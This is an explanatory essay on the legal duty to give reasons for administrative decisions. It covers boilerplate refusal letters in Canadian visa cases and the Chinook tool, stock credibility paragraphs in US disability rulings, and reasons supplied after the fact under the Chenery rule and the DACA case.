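# Boilerplate, After-the-Fact Rationales and AI-Written Reasons: When a Duty to Give Reasons Stops Revealing Why a Decision Was Made

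## What a duty to give reasons requires and what it is for

A duty to give reasons is a legal obligation on a decision-maker to state why it decided as it did. It falls mainly on public administration, meaning the officials and agencies that issue visas and licences, pay benefits, award and cancel grants, and write the detailed rules that statutes leave open. An official discharges the duty in writing, such as in a paragraph of a refusal letter, a formal decision or a preamble to a new rule. That text is the stated reason. The actual ground is the consideration or process that produced the decision. Lawyers mostly treat the two as the same, and much of what courts and scholars claim for the duty depends on their being the same. But a statute can compel an official to write a reason without ensuring that it is the actual ground.

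Much of government has no legal duty to give reasons. The law professor Donald Kochan (2026), in *The Declaration of Independence as Kindling the American Culture of Reason-Giving*, points out that in the United States no law requires Congress, the courts or, for the most part, the President to explain a decision, and juries do not usually explain theirs. Agencies are the exception. Outside the United States, common law courts historically did not require administrators to give reasons. Janina Boughey (2021), in *The Culture of Justification in Administrative Law*, describes a shift over recent decades towards what the South African scholar Etienne Mureinik called a culture of justification, in which a government's leadership rests on "the cogency of the case offered in defence of its decisions".

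### Who owes reasons, and when

The main American statute is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. An agency that turns down a written application or petition in one of its proceedings must promptly notify the applicant and state the grounds. An agency that issues a binding rule must include a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. The Yale administrative lawyer Jerry Mashaw (2007) writes in *Reasoned Administration* that this phrase had little effect for some twenty years. Then Congress gave agencies very broad powers over car safety, workplaces and pollution. Industry sued, and judges began to read the statements closely.

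The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The federal road-safety agency had repealed a rule requiring new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. It expected carmakers to choose belts that passengers could detach. The Supreme Court found the repeal arbitrary because a problem with detachable belts was at most a reason to amend the rule, for instance by requiring airbags, and the agency had never discussed that option. Under the *State Farm* test, an agency must examine the relevant data and give an explanation that rationally links the facts it found to its choice.

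Judicial review is a court's examination of whether an official decision was lawful, not whether the court would have made the same choice. Judges who may not tell an agency that its policy is unreasonable can still tell it that its explanation is inadequate, which Mashaw calls the "proceduralization of rationality." They often do so, though the count Kochan cites is old. In 1985, an inadequate rationale accounted for 20.7% of remands, which are court orders sending a decision back to the agency to make or explain again. The agency can then reconsider its decision or just write a better explanation for it.

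Canadian officials do not have to give reasons for every decision. Whether fairness requires them depends on factors such as the kind of decision, the statute it is made under, and how much the outcome matters to the person affected. Advocates for the Rule of Law's *The Limits of a Culture of Justification* treats the lack of a universal duty as a trade-off in which the state gains efficiency but loses some assurance that its decisions are lawful.

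Where officials do owe reasons, the governing case is the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019). Alexander Vavilov grew up believing he was a Canadian citizen by birth, but his parents turned out to be Russian spies living under false names. In 2014 the Registrar of Citizenship cancelled his certificate, on the view that he fell under a statutory exception for children of a foreign government's representatives or employees. The court held that the exception could not reasonably apply to children whose parents lacked diplomatic privileges and immunities. More generally, it held that a reasonable decision rests on a coherent chain of reasoning and fits the facts and law that constrain the official. Even if the result is defensible, the official must justify it to the person it affects through the reasons given. If the decision threatens someone's liberty or livelihood,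 the reasons must show that the official considered that consequence.

The European Union's founding texts include a duty to give reasons. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the institutions to state the reasons for their legal acts, including general regulations. Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, binding since 2009, includes the administration's duty to give reasons in a right to good administration. An early example is the case of Heylens, a football trainer whose Belgian diploma France had refused to recognise. In 1987 the Court of Justice held that the authority had to tell him why, so that he could judge "with full knowledge of the relevant facts" whether a lawsuit was worth bringing. Under the EU's code of conduct for officials, which Mashaw also describes, officials should avoid brief or vague grounds. They may send a standard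 reply when a decision affects many people alike, but must then give an individual explanation to anyone who asks.

Courts in these places do not expect a complete account. An official must deal with the central issues but need not answer every argument or make a finding on every subordinate point. The Supreme Court of Canada thought that requiring officials to do so would paralyse administration.

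### What the duty is for

On one view, drafting reasons improves the decision itself. The Supreme Court of Canada wrote that the process "necessarily encourages" officials to examine their own thinking more carefully, and that it can alert them to gaps they had not noticed. The court was drawing on the experience of judges, who write their reasons at length and sometimes find that they cannot write an opinion that supports their initial conclusion. "Necessarily" is too strong, because an official who picks a paragraph from a menu does not go through that process.

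Reasons also let the affected person contest the decision and let a court review it, two purposes that appear together in the case law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about welfare payments, the US Supreme Court said the decision-maker should state reasons and indicate the evidence, to show that the decision rested on the hearing and the legal rules. Mashaw interprets this as a guard against the hearing being a charade. For new rules, a federal appeals court explained in 1968 that judges could not be expected to search the record and work out a rationale on the agency's behalf. They needed to see which major policy issues had come up and "why the agency reacted to them as it did".

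Reasons also serve people who are neither judges nor parties. Superiors, legislators and auditors use them to monitor officials, and they can learn about a decision with little effort when an aggrieved citizen shows them the letter explaining it. A reason that satisfies one audience may not satisfy another. In Mashaw's example, "my immediate supervisor told me to do so" may be enough for the head of the bureau but not for a parliamentary committee. This accountability matters more because voters do not choose administrators. According to an argument that goes back to Max Weber, administrators base their claim to authority on their knowledge, and Mashaw adds that their explanations are the only evidence that they used it.

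Mashaw thinks the standard account of the right to reasons misses a deeper point. On that account, the right exists to protect a hearing or a court's review, so it doesn't apply where neither is available. In the United States, someone who asks an agency to enforce its rules against a polluting neighbour generally has no right to a hearing, no right to review if the agency declines, and so no right to be told why. Mashaw draws instead on the philosopher John Gardner, for whom having reasons for what we do is part of being a rational agent. On this view, coercing people without reasons treats them as objects of power. If that is right, officials owe reasons in many cases that courts can't review. The usual objection is that this would be too burdensome, but Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote in a 1972 dissent that "it is not burdensome to give reasons when reasons exist."

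In *Giving Reasons* (1995), which Kochan relies on for this point, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued that a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports. A visa officer who refuses an applicant "because she has less than 5,000 euros" has in effect announced a rule for everyone with less than 5,000 euros. The officer is then committed to treating the next such applicant the same way, unless there is a good ground for an exception. Sherwin similarly writes that judges make law for future cases when they explain their decisions. Administrators are freer than judges to depart from their past decisions, though in Canada they must explain a departure from long-standing practice.

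The commitment Schauer describes lets outsiders check later decisions against the announced rule. It also gives officials a motive to be vague, since a reason with no content commits them to nothing. Officials are committed to the reason they wrote, whether or not it was the actual ground for the decision.

### Three senses of "reason"

These purposes do not all require the same thing, because the word "reason" is ambiguous. Hasan Dindjer's *What Makes an Administrative Decision Unreasonable?* (2021) sets out the distinctions philosophers use. A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an action. A building project's economic potential counts in its favour even if the planning officer never notices it. A motivating reason is a consideration that the officer took to count in favour of the decision and acted on. A "reason" can also be simply a causal explanation. "The department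 rejected the application because it was understaffed" may be true even if nobody in the department regarded understaffing as a point against the applicant. The actual ground of a decision can be a motivating reason or a cause of this last kind, and often both are involved.

Dindjer argues that English courts judge whether a decision was reasonable by the reasons that motivated it, so a good reason that played no part cannot justify the decision. His evidence includes the textbook example of an unreasonable act, dismissing a teacher because she has red hair. Other facts might have justified dismissing her, but the decision is absurd because her hair colour was the reason for it. Under the traditional English formula, the test is whether any reasonable authority could have reached the decision, which, taken literally, would make the actual reasons irrelevant. Dindjer's reading fits the cases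 better, and the approach in *Vavilov* is close to it.

If a duty to give reasons is meant to make officials think, the text has to contain the official's motivating reasons, and the official has to work them out while the outcome is still open. Justifying a result reached on other grounds also takes effort, but that effort does not affect the result. A person who wants to contest a decision also needs to know the official's motivating reasons, since she has to rebut them. Often she also needs to know what caused the decision. Telling her only that some good reason exists for the outcome may help her predict whether she would lose in court, but it does little else for her.

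Judicial review needs a stated reason that both justifies the decision and motivated it. Judges test the justification by comparing the reason with the facts and the law. This comparison doesn't show whether the reason motivated the decision. Judges mostly presume that it did, and the rule against reasons supplied later exists partly to protect that presumption. Legislative oversight depends more on knowing what caused decisions. A committee that wants to know why refusals have doubled for one nationality won't find out from ten thousand letters that each cite a lawful consideration.

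It is harder to say whether respect for the person requires the actual reasons for a decision or only a good justification. Mashaw writes that people can accept a decision they disagree with if it is explicable as "a plausible instance of rational collective action". Read literally, this requires only a justification, which someone who had no part in the decision could supply. Boughey's conclusion is stricter. If the main purpose of reasons is to show respect for the dignity of those affected, a court may not fill the gaps in an official's reasons with better ones of its own, but if the purpose is to satisfy the court, it sometimes may. Boughey's view seems sounder, because giving someone an excellent argument that had nothing to do with the decision in her case does not treat her with respect, and she would hardly feel respected if she found out.

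### A visa refusal

Suppose a government uses a program to give each visitor visa application a risk score that depends heavily on nationality. A woman applies for a two-week visit. Her bank statement shows 4,000 euros, but the published guidance suggests 5,000. The program marks her file red. The officer, who refuses nearly every red file, refuses hers and gives the reason as "insufficient assets".

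The stated reason is a good one as far as it goes. It is sensible to ask about funds, and hers fall short of the guidance. A judge who applied *State Farm* or *Vavilov* and looked only at the letter and the bank statement would find a fact, a choice and a rational link between them, though a Canadian judge might ask why the officer gave so much weight to a modest shortfall.

Whether the stated reason was the actual ground is a separate question, which we can examine by changing one fact at a time. The officer would still refuse the visa if she had 8,000 euros and the score stayed red, but would grant it if she still had 4,000 euros and the score were green. Her assets therefore made no difference. If the officer knows this, the reason in the letter is a pretext, meaning a stated reason that the decision-maker knows was not the actual ground.

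The case is less clear if the officer approves green files with little scrutiny but reads red ones line by line. Suppose this officer studies the applicant's bank statement, honestly concludes that 4,000 euros is too little, and refuses her for that reason. "Insufficient assets" is then the motivating reason, not a pretext. But applicants with the same savings and a more favoured passport never get the close reading, so nationality still explains why she was refused and they were not. The letter omits this, though it is what she would most want to know.

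She thinks she understands the decision, so she saves for a year and applies again with 8,000 euros. The officer who works from the score refuses her again, perhaps under another heading. If the letter had candidly given her risk score of 81, she would have known what the officer acted on. But without knowing what goes into the score or how much her nationality counted, she still could not have challenged it or done anything about it.

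On Schauer's account, writing "insufficient assets" committed the officer to treating everyone with 4,000 euros as having too little. Comparing a few hundred files would expose the officer by showing that the office does not keep to this commitment, but the applicant has only her own file.

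## When stock wording counts as a reason

Officials who refuse thousands of visas usually write their reasons using boilerplate, stock wording that they reuse across cases with little or no change. *Unreasonable Immigration Refusals on the Rise in Canada* (Creates and Trecroce, 2025), a paper from an Ottawa law firm, lists some common phrases. Officers refuse people "based on the purpose of your visit" or "based on your travel history", and tell students that similar programmes exist closer to home at lower cost.

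A decision-maker can reuse wording and still give adequate reasons. Under Canadian regulations, an officer can issue a visitor visa only if satisfied that the visitor will leave when the authorised stay ends. Rephrasing that rule for each applicant would only introduce mistakes. The same sentence can also be a complete reason in thousands of letters. For example, "You did not sign the form" fully explains a refusal for a missing signature. Stock wording becomes a problem when it replaces a judgment about one person's evidence.

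A substitution test helps to tell whether stock wording counts as a reason. The test is to put the sentence given as the reason into a file that differs in a way that ought to matter to the decision. If the sentence fits the second file just as well, it does not explain the decision in either. "You did not sign the form" would be false in a signed file. "Your assets are insufficient for the purpose of travel" could go to an applicant with 400 euros or to one with 40,000, because the officer has not said how much would have been enough.

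The test can catch empty reasons, but an officer can get around it by adding the applicant's age and occupation to a stock sentence, which still explains nothing. The test also does not catch false reasons, which can be highly specific. A Canadian refusal of 2026, for example, cited invented job duties.

### Two Canadian refusals

Ziba Mirrajaby, a citizen of Iran, applied in July 2024 to spend two weeks in Canada with her husband, who was working there, and her son applied to travel with her. An officer refused both applications on 31 July in identical words. The form letters gave three grounds: the officer doubted that they would leave Canada, thought their finances were insufficient for the trip, and thought its purpose was inconsistent with a temporary stay.

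The officer's notes in the department's case system added little. The officer found the applicant's assets insufficient for the applicant "(and any accompanying family member(s), if applicable)", although the file would have shown whether a family member was coming. In the one passage about this family, the officer recorded that the husband had obtained his work permit under a temporary public policy, and did not think him well enough established to support a relative, but again did not explain why.

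In *Mirrajaby v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2025), Canada's Federal Court set both refusals aside. Justice John Norris saw nothing wrong with templates in themselves, as long as the reasons, read alongside the file and the law, explain the decision. But the family had filed detailed financial information, and the officer did not explain why the funds it showed would not cover a brief visit. Norris called the finding "incomprehensible" without any analysis. He noted that the two sets of reasons were identical but did not rest his decision on that. That seems right, since mother and son shared a trip and a host, and an honest explanation would have been much the same for both.

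Mirrajaby won her case without learning why the officer thought she had too little money. By then it was August 2025, a year after the planned visit, so the judge saw no point in sending the applications back and left the family free to apply again to a different officer.

Seven months later, the same court upheld a refusal with very similar wording. In the Federal Court's *Shaterhosseini v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2026), an Iranian man wanted to visit his common-law spouse and their children in Vancouver. The officer refused him on the grounds that he had significant family ties in Canada, lacked them elsewhere, and had given a purpose that did not fit a temporary stay. He had listed his parents and four siblings in Iran on his form and written that his ties there were strong, but he pointed to no other evidence. Justice Phuong Ngo held that the officer could infer from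 the presence of his immediate family in Canada that he had less motivation to leave. She wrote that boilerplate may be reasonable if "the conclusion flows from the premises" or if the wording gives no cause to doubt that the officer considered the facts.

Both officers used stock wording, so the difference lay in the files. Mirrajaby had submitted detailed evidence on the point the officer decided against her, and a reader could not work out how the officer had reached that finding despite it. Shaterhosseini's file contained an obvious fact against him and little in his favour. The substitution test gives roughly the same result. "Significant family ties in Canada" would be false of a man whose partner and children lived in Tehran, while the finding about Mirrajaby's assets could go into almost any file. The other half of the Shaterhosseini refusal does less well on this test, because a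 man with six close relatives in Iran could fairly ask what "significant" meant.

So the more evidence an applicant files, the more the officer must explain. This makes sense as a rule about justification, but it probably also favours applicants who can pay someone to prepare a thorough file.

The extra explanation can be short. In the Federal Court's *Khosravi v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023), an engineer who had become a tour guide wanted a one-year diploma in hotel and tourism management so that she could build a resort on family land in northern Iran. The officer used three recurring sentences: she had already studied at a higher level, the course looked redundant, and it was not worth its cost. Justice Sébastien Grammond wrote that the officer needed to explain, "perhaps in one sentence", why a hotel management course was redundant for someone who had never run a hotel.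 He inferred that the officer had noted a few facts and generated the reasons "by ticking boxes".

The Federal Court will not supply a reason that the officer did not give. In *Ilyas v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2025), an officer refused a Pakistani entrepreneur's application, saying that his business purpose was "insufficiently substantiated" and adding only the standard doubt that he would leave. The government's lawyer suggested that the officer had wanted an itinerary or similar documents. Justice Darren Thorne agreed that this might have been a valid reason if the officer had given it.

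At least one judge has questioned the use of standard letters in general. In *Kashefi*, discussed in *Issue #140* (2024) of a Canadian administrative law newsletter, Justice Pentney found an officer's reasons "simply too generic". Pentney added that there may be legitimate questions about whether standard letters "devoid of any meaningful details" are consistent with the culture of justification that *Vavilov* called for.

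### Chinook and its ready-made reasons

Officers processed some of these applications with Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel that the Canadian immigration department developed in 2018 to cope with rising numbers of applications. According to the Federal Court in *Mehrara v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2024), one module arranges information from the case system in columns, such as age and marital status, so that an officer can take in a file quickly, and another supplies pre-written reasons for refusal, which the officer can tailor to the applicant. Creates and Trecroce call the tool AI-assisted, but the department says that Chinook uses no AI for decision-making and does not recommend outcomes, according to Karas and Asadi's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (2026).

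Fatemah Mehrara ran a production business in Iran until the pandemic halted it. A Canadian university accepted her for a master's degree in management, and she applied for a study permit, planning to bring her son. The officer refused the application, doubting that she would go home and that the course was a "logical progression" of her career. According to the notes, the officer had processed the file with the help of a tool called Chinook. Mehrara challenged both the officer's reasons and the use of Chinook.

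Her challenge to the reasons succeeded. She had explained in detail which skills she lacked and how the degree would help her start another business, so the officer had to explain why that account was unconvincing. The officer had also written that travelling with her child weakened her ties to Iran, although her husband was staying there. Drawing on an earlier case, Justice Michael Battista objected that this reasoning would in effect mean refusing everyone who travels with a relative. Schauer's point about generality applies to this stock sentence, because the officer had announced a rule that the department could hardly have meant.

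Mehrara's challenge to Chinook failed. Canadian courts presume that an official has considered all the evidence in the file, since otherwise officials would have to list and analyse every document. Mehrara asked the court to drop this presumption for files processed with Chinook, arguing that an officer working from a summary might never open the originals. Battista refused, reasoning that an applicant can already overcome the presumption by pointing to important evidence that the reasons do not address.

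She also argued that the official record was incomplete. Chinook lets officers make working notes, which the user manual compares to a "post-it note". The department deletes these notes daily. Battista held that she was not entitled to the notes. He accepted that they were evidence of the officer's thought process, but held that an officer's thoughts are "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all" to assessing the reasons.

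The court compares the evidence with the final text and does not ask what else the officer was thinking, so an officer who adds a sentence about the study plan has considered it, as far as a judge can tell. The applicant also has to connect the tool to a specific error, which is difficult to prove. The records that might show the connection no longer exist, so her lawyers did not file a motion to obtain them.

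Battista wrote that this daily deletion "may not reflect best practice", particularly in files with a risk indicator, which is an alert to officers about a trend of concern. The department derives some of these alerts by searching past applications for patterns linked to fraud and other bad outcomes. Mehrara's file had no risk indicator, but in a file that has one, the alert could be the real reason for a refusal that the officer attributes to doubts about family ties, much like the red score in the earlier example.

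Other challenges to Chinook have failed for similar reasons. Karas and Asadi describe two decisions from 2023, *Haghshenas* and *Raja*, in which the court rejected general objections to the tool because the applicants had no evidence that it had affected their cases. In *Ilyas*, the applicant pointed out that three entries in his file all had the time 4:47:48 pm, and argued that no human had made the decision. The Federal Court found no evidence for this, and the file contained an officer's identification number.

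Refusal rates don't settle the matter either. Creates and Trecroce report that in 2021 the department refused 51% of the study permit applications it handled with Chinook, compared with an average of 40%, and 42% of the visitor visa applications, compared with 26%. These differences could mean that the tool encourages refusals or that the department used it more for weaker applications.

### Disbelieved claimants and detained suspects

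American judges have been harsher about one paragraph in disability benefit decisions. The Social Security Administration pays benefits to people who cannot work, and agency officials called administrative law judges hold hearings on disputed claims. Many claims depend on whether the official believes what the claimant says about pain.

In 2010 a federal appeals court heard three such cases on one day and found nearly the same paragraph in all of them. In each, the official accepted that the claimant's condition could cause the symptoms but found the claimant's account of their severity "not entirely credible". Posner (2010), in *Denise Parker v. Michael Astrue*, called this "meaningless boilerplate" because it doesn't show how much of the testimony the official believed. An official could use the same wording after rejecting a tenth of the testimony or all of it.

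One of the claimants was Nary Kheng, a refugee with post-traumatic stress disorder who had been tortured by the Khmer Rouge as a teenager. The official inserted the paragraph in her decision too, though nothing else he wrote suggested that he doubted her. The paragraph completely fails the substitution test here, because it rejects testimony that the official did not reject.

The agency's officials later used a revised version of the template, which Posner (2012), in *Christine Bjornson v. Michael Astrue*, thought "even worse". Bjornson had severe headaches after repeated brain and spinal surgery. An expert had testified that no job would be open to her if she needed to lie down for even an hour at irregular times during the workday, so her claim depended on whether the official believed her. He wrote that he disbelieved her statements wherever they conflicted with "the above residual functional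 capacity assessment". Residual functional capacity is the agency's term for the work a person can still do. Posner wrote that this "gets things backwards", since an official can't assess that capacity without first deciding how bad the headaches are.

The agency itself had drafted the template, and its lawyer defended it as an indispensable aid to overworked officials. When the court asked him what the template meant, he admitted he did not know.

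This goes beyond the emptiness of the Canadian reasons, because the stock sentence misreported the order of the official's reasoning. Posner could see from the rest of the decision that the official had decided Bjornson was exaggerating and had then assessed her capacity on that basis. The official need not have intended to mislead anyone, since the agency had supplied the words.

The paragraph does not invalidate a decision that gives real reasons elsewhere. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary of *Loveless v. Colvin*, the official used the standard wording but also justified the credibility finding from the evidence, and the court upheld the decision. The decision in *Alan J. Best v. Nancy A. Berryhill* (2018) was also upheld. The official found Best, who had back and neck pain, "not fully credible", then cited his doctor's notes, which recorded only slightly reduced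 mobility, and his wife's account of his activities, which described fewer limits than his own. The court thought Best was making too much of where one paragraph appeared in a 19-page decision. So American judges, like Canadian ones, mostly look past the boilerplate for an explanation elsewhere. This is fair to agencies, but it gives them little incentive to delete a paragraph that their own lawyers cannot explain.

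The leading European cases concern liberty. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a court that keeps a suspect in custody before trial must give "relevant and sufficient" reasons, such as a real risk that the suspect will flee. In *Buzadji v. Moldova* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights could compare a series of decisions about one man. When the Moldovan courts first detained him, they rejected the prosecutor's claims that he might abscond or tamper with evidence. They relied instead on a risk that he would collude with his sons, which the prosecutor had not raised. When they extended his detention on 16 May 2007, they adopted the claims they had just rejected, without explaining what had changed. Over the following weeks they rejected and accepted the same claims again.

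The Strasbourg court called this reasoning "stereotyped and abstract" because the judges listed grounds without trying to show how those grounds applied to him. The reversals are strong evidence that the listed risks did not determine the decisions, but a visa applicant with only one letter has nothing to compare it with.

Repetition alone does not breach the Convention. In *Novikov v. Ukraine* (2026), the European Court of Human Rights considered a complaint from a robbery suspect whose detention a Ukrainian court had extended six times in 2015 by referring to the grounds of an earlier order. The European Court restated that such reasoning may not be "abstract, general or stereotyped", but it rejected the complaint because, as in *Shaterhosseini*, the facts on file provided the justification missing from the wording. The man's previous convictions pointed to a risk of reoffending, and the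 local court had released him once it considered the grounds no longer relevant.

Rulings against stock reasons do not necessarily change what officials do. In *Zherebin v. Russia* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights counted more than 110 earlier judgments against Russia over excessive pre-trial detention, with about 700 further applications pending. Russia's own Supreme Court had complained in 2006 that judges were formally repeating the statutory grounds without citing facts. Prosecutors' requests for custody later fell from 208,416 in 2009 to 146,354 in 2014, but Russian courts granted 90% of them in 2009 and 91% in 2014. The many judgments against Russia make it hard to believe that the rate was this high because prosecutors brought only strong cases.

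### How much a stock reason can tell anyone

Information theory, the mathematics of communication, gives a measure of how much a choice among stock reasons can convey. Suppose an office has eight stock reasons and puts one in each refusal letter. If all eight are equally likely, an outsider needs three yes-or-no questions to find out which one a letter contains, since each answer halves the possibilities. The choice of reason therefore carries 3 bits of information.

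Now suppose the office uses one reason in 90% of refusals and divides the other 10% equally among the remaining seven. The average information is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all eight reasons, where p is each reason's share of refusals. The common reason contributes 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.14 bits. The seven rare reasons, each with a share of 1/70, together contribute 0.1 × log₂ 70, or about 0.61 bits. The total is about 0.75 bits, a quarter of the earlier figure. Most refused applicants receive less than this average, because the common letter carries only about 0.15 bits to anyone who knows how often the office uses each reason.

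Real letters often combine several reasons, which raises the limit on how much information a letter can convey. If officers ticked each of eight boxes in half of all letters, independently of the other boxes, the limit would be 8 bits.

These numbers measure how much the letters differ, not whether they are true. An officer who picked one of the eight reasons at random, without opening a file, would score the full 3 bits. An office where nine in ten rejected applicants lacked money could send honest letters and score only 0.75 bits. A low figure is only a reason to look more closely at a sample of files.

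### The case for boilerplate

Defenders of boilerplate usually point to the number of decisions. Canada received 6.3 million new applications and extensions for temporary residence in 2023, according to Creates and Trecroce. In *Khosravi* the Federal Court accepted that visa officers face "a deluge of applications", and even the judges who set refusals aside do not ask for long reasons. Standard wording is also supposed to promote consistency, and it keeps processing cheap, which benefits both approved and refused applicants.

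The argument from volume is weaker than it looks, because judges have asked for so little. If one specific sentence takes an officer two minutes, writing one for each of a million refusals would take about 33,000 hours, or the annual work of some twenty officers. That is a real burden, but a manageable one for a department of that size. The sentence takes so little time, however, only if the officer has already read the evidence. An officer who hasn't must first read the file. A department that has no time for the sentence therefore has no time to consider the application, and by pleading volume it is in effect asking the courts to accept refusals made without that consideration.

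Consistent wording does not guarantee consistent decisions. Two officers can both write "insufficient assets" when one expects $3,000 and the other $10,000, and the shared phrase hides the disagreement. Creates and Trecroce report that practitioners see near-identical applications receive opposite results. Stating the threshold in the reasons would commit the office to it, in the way Schauer described.

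Stock reasons shift part of the burden onto applicants and courts. People filed more than 24,000 immigration cases in Canada's Federal Court in 2024, and court staff expected between 31,000 and 33,000 in 2025. A case now takes 14 to 18 months, too long for someone who wants to attend a wedding or start a course. Yet the 2024 figure is only about one case for every 400 immigration applications the department processed that year, including approvals. Creates and Trecroce argue that officers know that few people will challenge them. They also write that a "meaningful proportion" of challenges succeed, but give no rate.

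The American figures are more precise but no easier to interpret. According to the Social Security Administration's *Court Remands and New Court Cases Filed*, claimants brought 12,256 new court cases in fiscal year 2010, and courts sent 6,072 cases back to the agency. In 2013 there were 18,779 new cases and 6,993 remands. In both years, courts sent back more than one case for every three filed. But cases can take years, so the remands in one year are not the outcomes of that year's filings, and they cover every kind of error. Claimants who sue are also not typical, and the many who don't sue may have stronger or weaker cases.

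The best way to answer the critics would be to write a better template. "You showed 4,000 euros; for a stay of this length we expect 5,000" is stock wording with two blanks. An officer can complete it in seconds, and it passes the substitution test and commits the office to a figure. Mirrajaby would have learned what she needed to know from it, if money was the real obstacle. But an officer who refused her for some other reason could have filled in the same two blanks.

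## Reasons supplied after the decision

In *Ilyas*, the case of the Pakistani entrepreneur, a Canadian judge would not let the government's lawyer supply a reason that the visa officer had left out. American courts have had a similar general rule since the Supreme Court decided *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* in 1943. They judge an agency's discretionary decision only on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. If those grounds are inadequate, a court may not uphold the decision on better ones, however obvious. The rule targets post hoc rationales, which are reasons composed after the decision.

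### The Chenery rule

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, was supervising the reorganisation of a company that controlled water, gas and electricity businesses in thirteen states. Between 1937 and 1940, while the SEC considered a series of plans, C. T. Chenery and other managers bought 12,407 of the company's preferred shares for about $328,000. The fourth plan would have converted those shares into stock with a book value of about $1.16 million. The SEC found no fraud and conceded that the managers had bought openly and at a fair price. It still refused to approve the plan until the company changed it to make the managers surrender these shares at cost plus 4% interest, while other shareholders converted theirs.

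The SEC justified its order by saying that judges had already forbidden such dealing in cases about trustees and others in positions of trust. The Supreme Court read those cases differently and found that courts did not bar directors from buying their own company's stock merely because they were directors. The SEC's lawyers then gave a new reason, that managers control the timing and course of a reorganisation and the agency's long experience of such cases justified a strict rule. Justice Felix Frankfurter accepted that the SEC could have made that judgment, but it had not, so a court had to assess the order by "what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

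Courts are more lenient with other decision-makers. Kevin Stack (2007) notes in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds that Congress never stated. An appeals court likewise affirms a trial judge who reached the right result for the wrong reason. Frankfurter thought it wasteful to send such a case back, since the appeals court can supply the correct legal ground and the trial judge would just enter the same judgment. But an appeals court cannot supply a finding of fact that only a jury may make. Frankfurter compared agencies to juries, because Congress had asked the SEC, not the courts, to decide what was fair to investors. The rule therefore applies only where the law leaves the agency a choice, as Murphy (2018) explains in *Chenery's Contemporaneous Rationale Principle and Chenery Cheating*.

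### The same order with new reasons

Justice Hugo Black, dissenting with two colleagues in 1943, wrote that the SEC could now change the form of its decision to satisfy the court, and he doubted that more words would make its purpose any clearer.

As Black had predicted, the SEC reaffirmed its order. It did so in February 1945 without hearing new evidence, according to a federal appeals court's 1946 opinion in *Chenery Corp. v. Securities & Exchange Commission*. This time it relied on its own experience. It reasoned that managers who buy shares during a reorganisation have both a motive and many opportunities to keep the market price low, for example through dividend policy or the way they present the accounts. Because it would be almost impossible to prove whether they had done so, the SEC would deny them the profit without proof of wrongdoing.

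The case returned to the Supreme Court, which upheld the order in *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1947). The Court acknowledged that the SEC had "recast its rationale and reached the same result", and treated this as a proper response to a remand. Justice Frank Murphy, who had joined Black's earlier dissent, wrote the opinion, and Frankfurter was now in the minority. Only four justices signed the opinion, as Lawson and Postell note in *Why the Court Should Reexamine Administrative Law's Chenery II Doctrine*.

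In dissent, Justice Robert Jackson called judicial review on these terms "a hopeless formality". He objected mainly that the SEC had taken people's property for doing something that no rule forbade. He also mocked the majority for deferring to the agency's experience with a problem that, by the majority's own account, the agency had never faced.

In 1941 the SEC had relied on a misreading of case law. The first ruling led it to set out, by 1945, an argument about conflicts of interest that investors, legislators and other managers could examine and dispute. But the SEC declined to announce a general rule and noted that surrender at cost might be wrong in other cases, so outsiders could not easily use its reasons to predict or check its next decision.

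Frankfurter had expected that the SEC could reach its result in other ways. In a letter to the Chief Justice nine days before the 1943 ruling, he agreed that a general rule against such purchases would have created "a totally different situation" (Frankfurter, 1943). He preferred to say so only "by innuendo", because the SEC might take an open statement as a hint to issue such a rule.

The litigation never established why the SEC ruled against the managers in 1941. Black believed that the commissioners had relied on their experience all along and had cited the court cases as support. If so, the 1945 reasons explained the original order more accurately than the 1941 reasons did. Or perhaps the commissioners had sincerely thought that case law settled the matter, and turned to their experience only when they needed another argument. The documents fit both accounts. The justices did not have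 to choose between them, because they tested the order by the basis on which it "purports to rest", which need not be its actual ground.

### Elaborate the old reasons or decide again

The leading modern case concerns Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), a programme the US Department of Homeland Security created in 2012 for people who had come to the country as children and had no legal status. They could apply for two years' protection from deportation, with permission to work, and about 700,000 did so. In September 2017 the Attorney General advised that the programme was unlawful. The next day Elaine Duke, the department's acting head, ended it on that ground.

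Several groups sued. In April 2018 a trial court found Duke's explanation inadequate and gave the department 90 days to write a fuller one. Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, responded with a memo in which she "declined to disturb" the decision and gave three reasons for it. She repeated that DACA was unlawful, and added that the department should avoid even legally doubtful policies and that there were policy grounds for ending the programme, such as showing that the government would enforce immigration law against everyone.

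In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court said that an agency whose reasons a court finds inadequate has two options. It can explain its original reasons more fully, without adding new ones, or it can make a new decision for any lawful reasons, following the procedures a new decision requires. Homeland Security Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen had left Acting Secretary Elaine Duke's decision to end DACA in place, so the justices considered only Duke's original reason, that DACA was unlawful.

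That claim did not support everything Duke had done. The legal objection was to work permits and other benefits, and Duke had not considered ending those while keeping the protection from deportation. She also had not considered that people had enrolled in courses, bought homes and started careers in reliance on the programme. The Court set her decision aside, though all parties agreed that the department could lawfully end DACA.

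Justice Brett Kavanaugh would have accepted Nielsen's memo. According to the Federalist Society's summary of the case, he thought it explained the decision reasonably. In his view, the *Chenery* rule restricts what lawyers may argue, not what a department head may say. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker". Benjamin Eidelson, who had co-written a brief for some of the challengers, defended this part of the ruling in *Unbundling DACA and Unpacking Regents* (2020).

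Roberts insisted on a new decision so that the public could respond to the government's real position in good time, people could be confident that the reasons were not just convenient for a lawsuit, and courts and challengers would not have to "chase a moving target".

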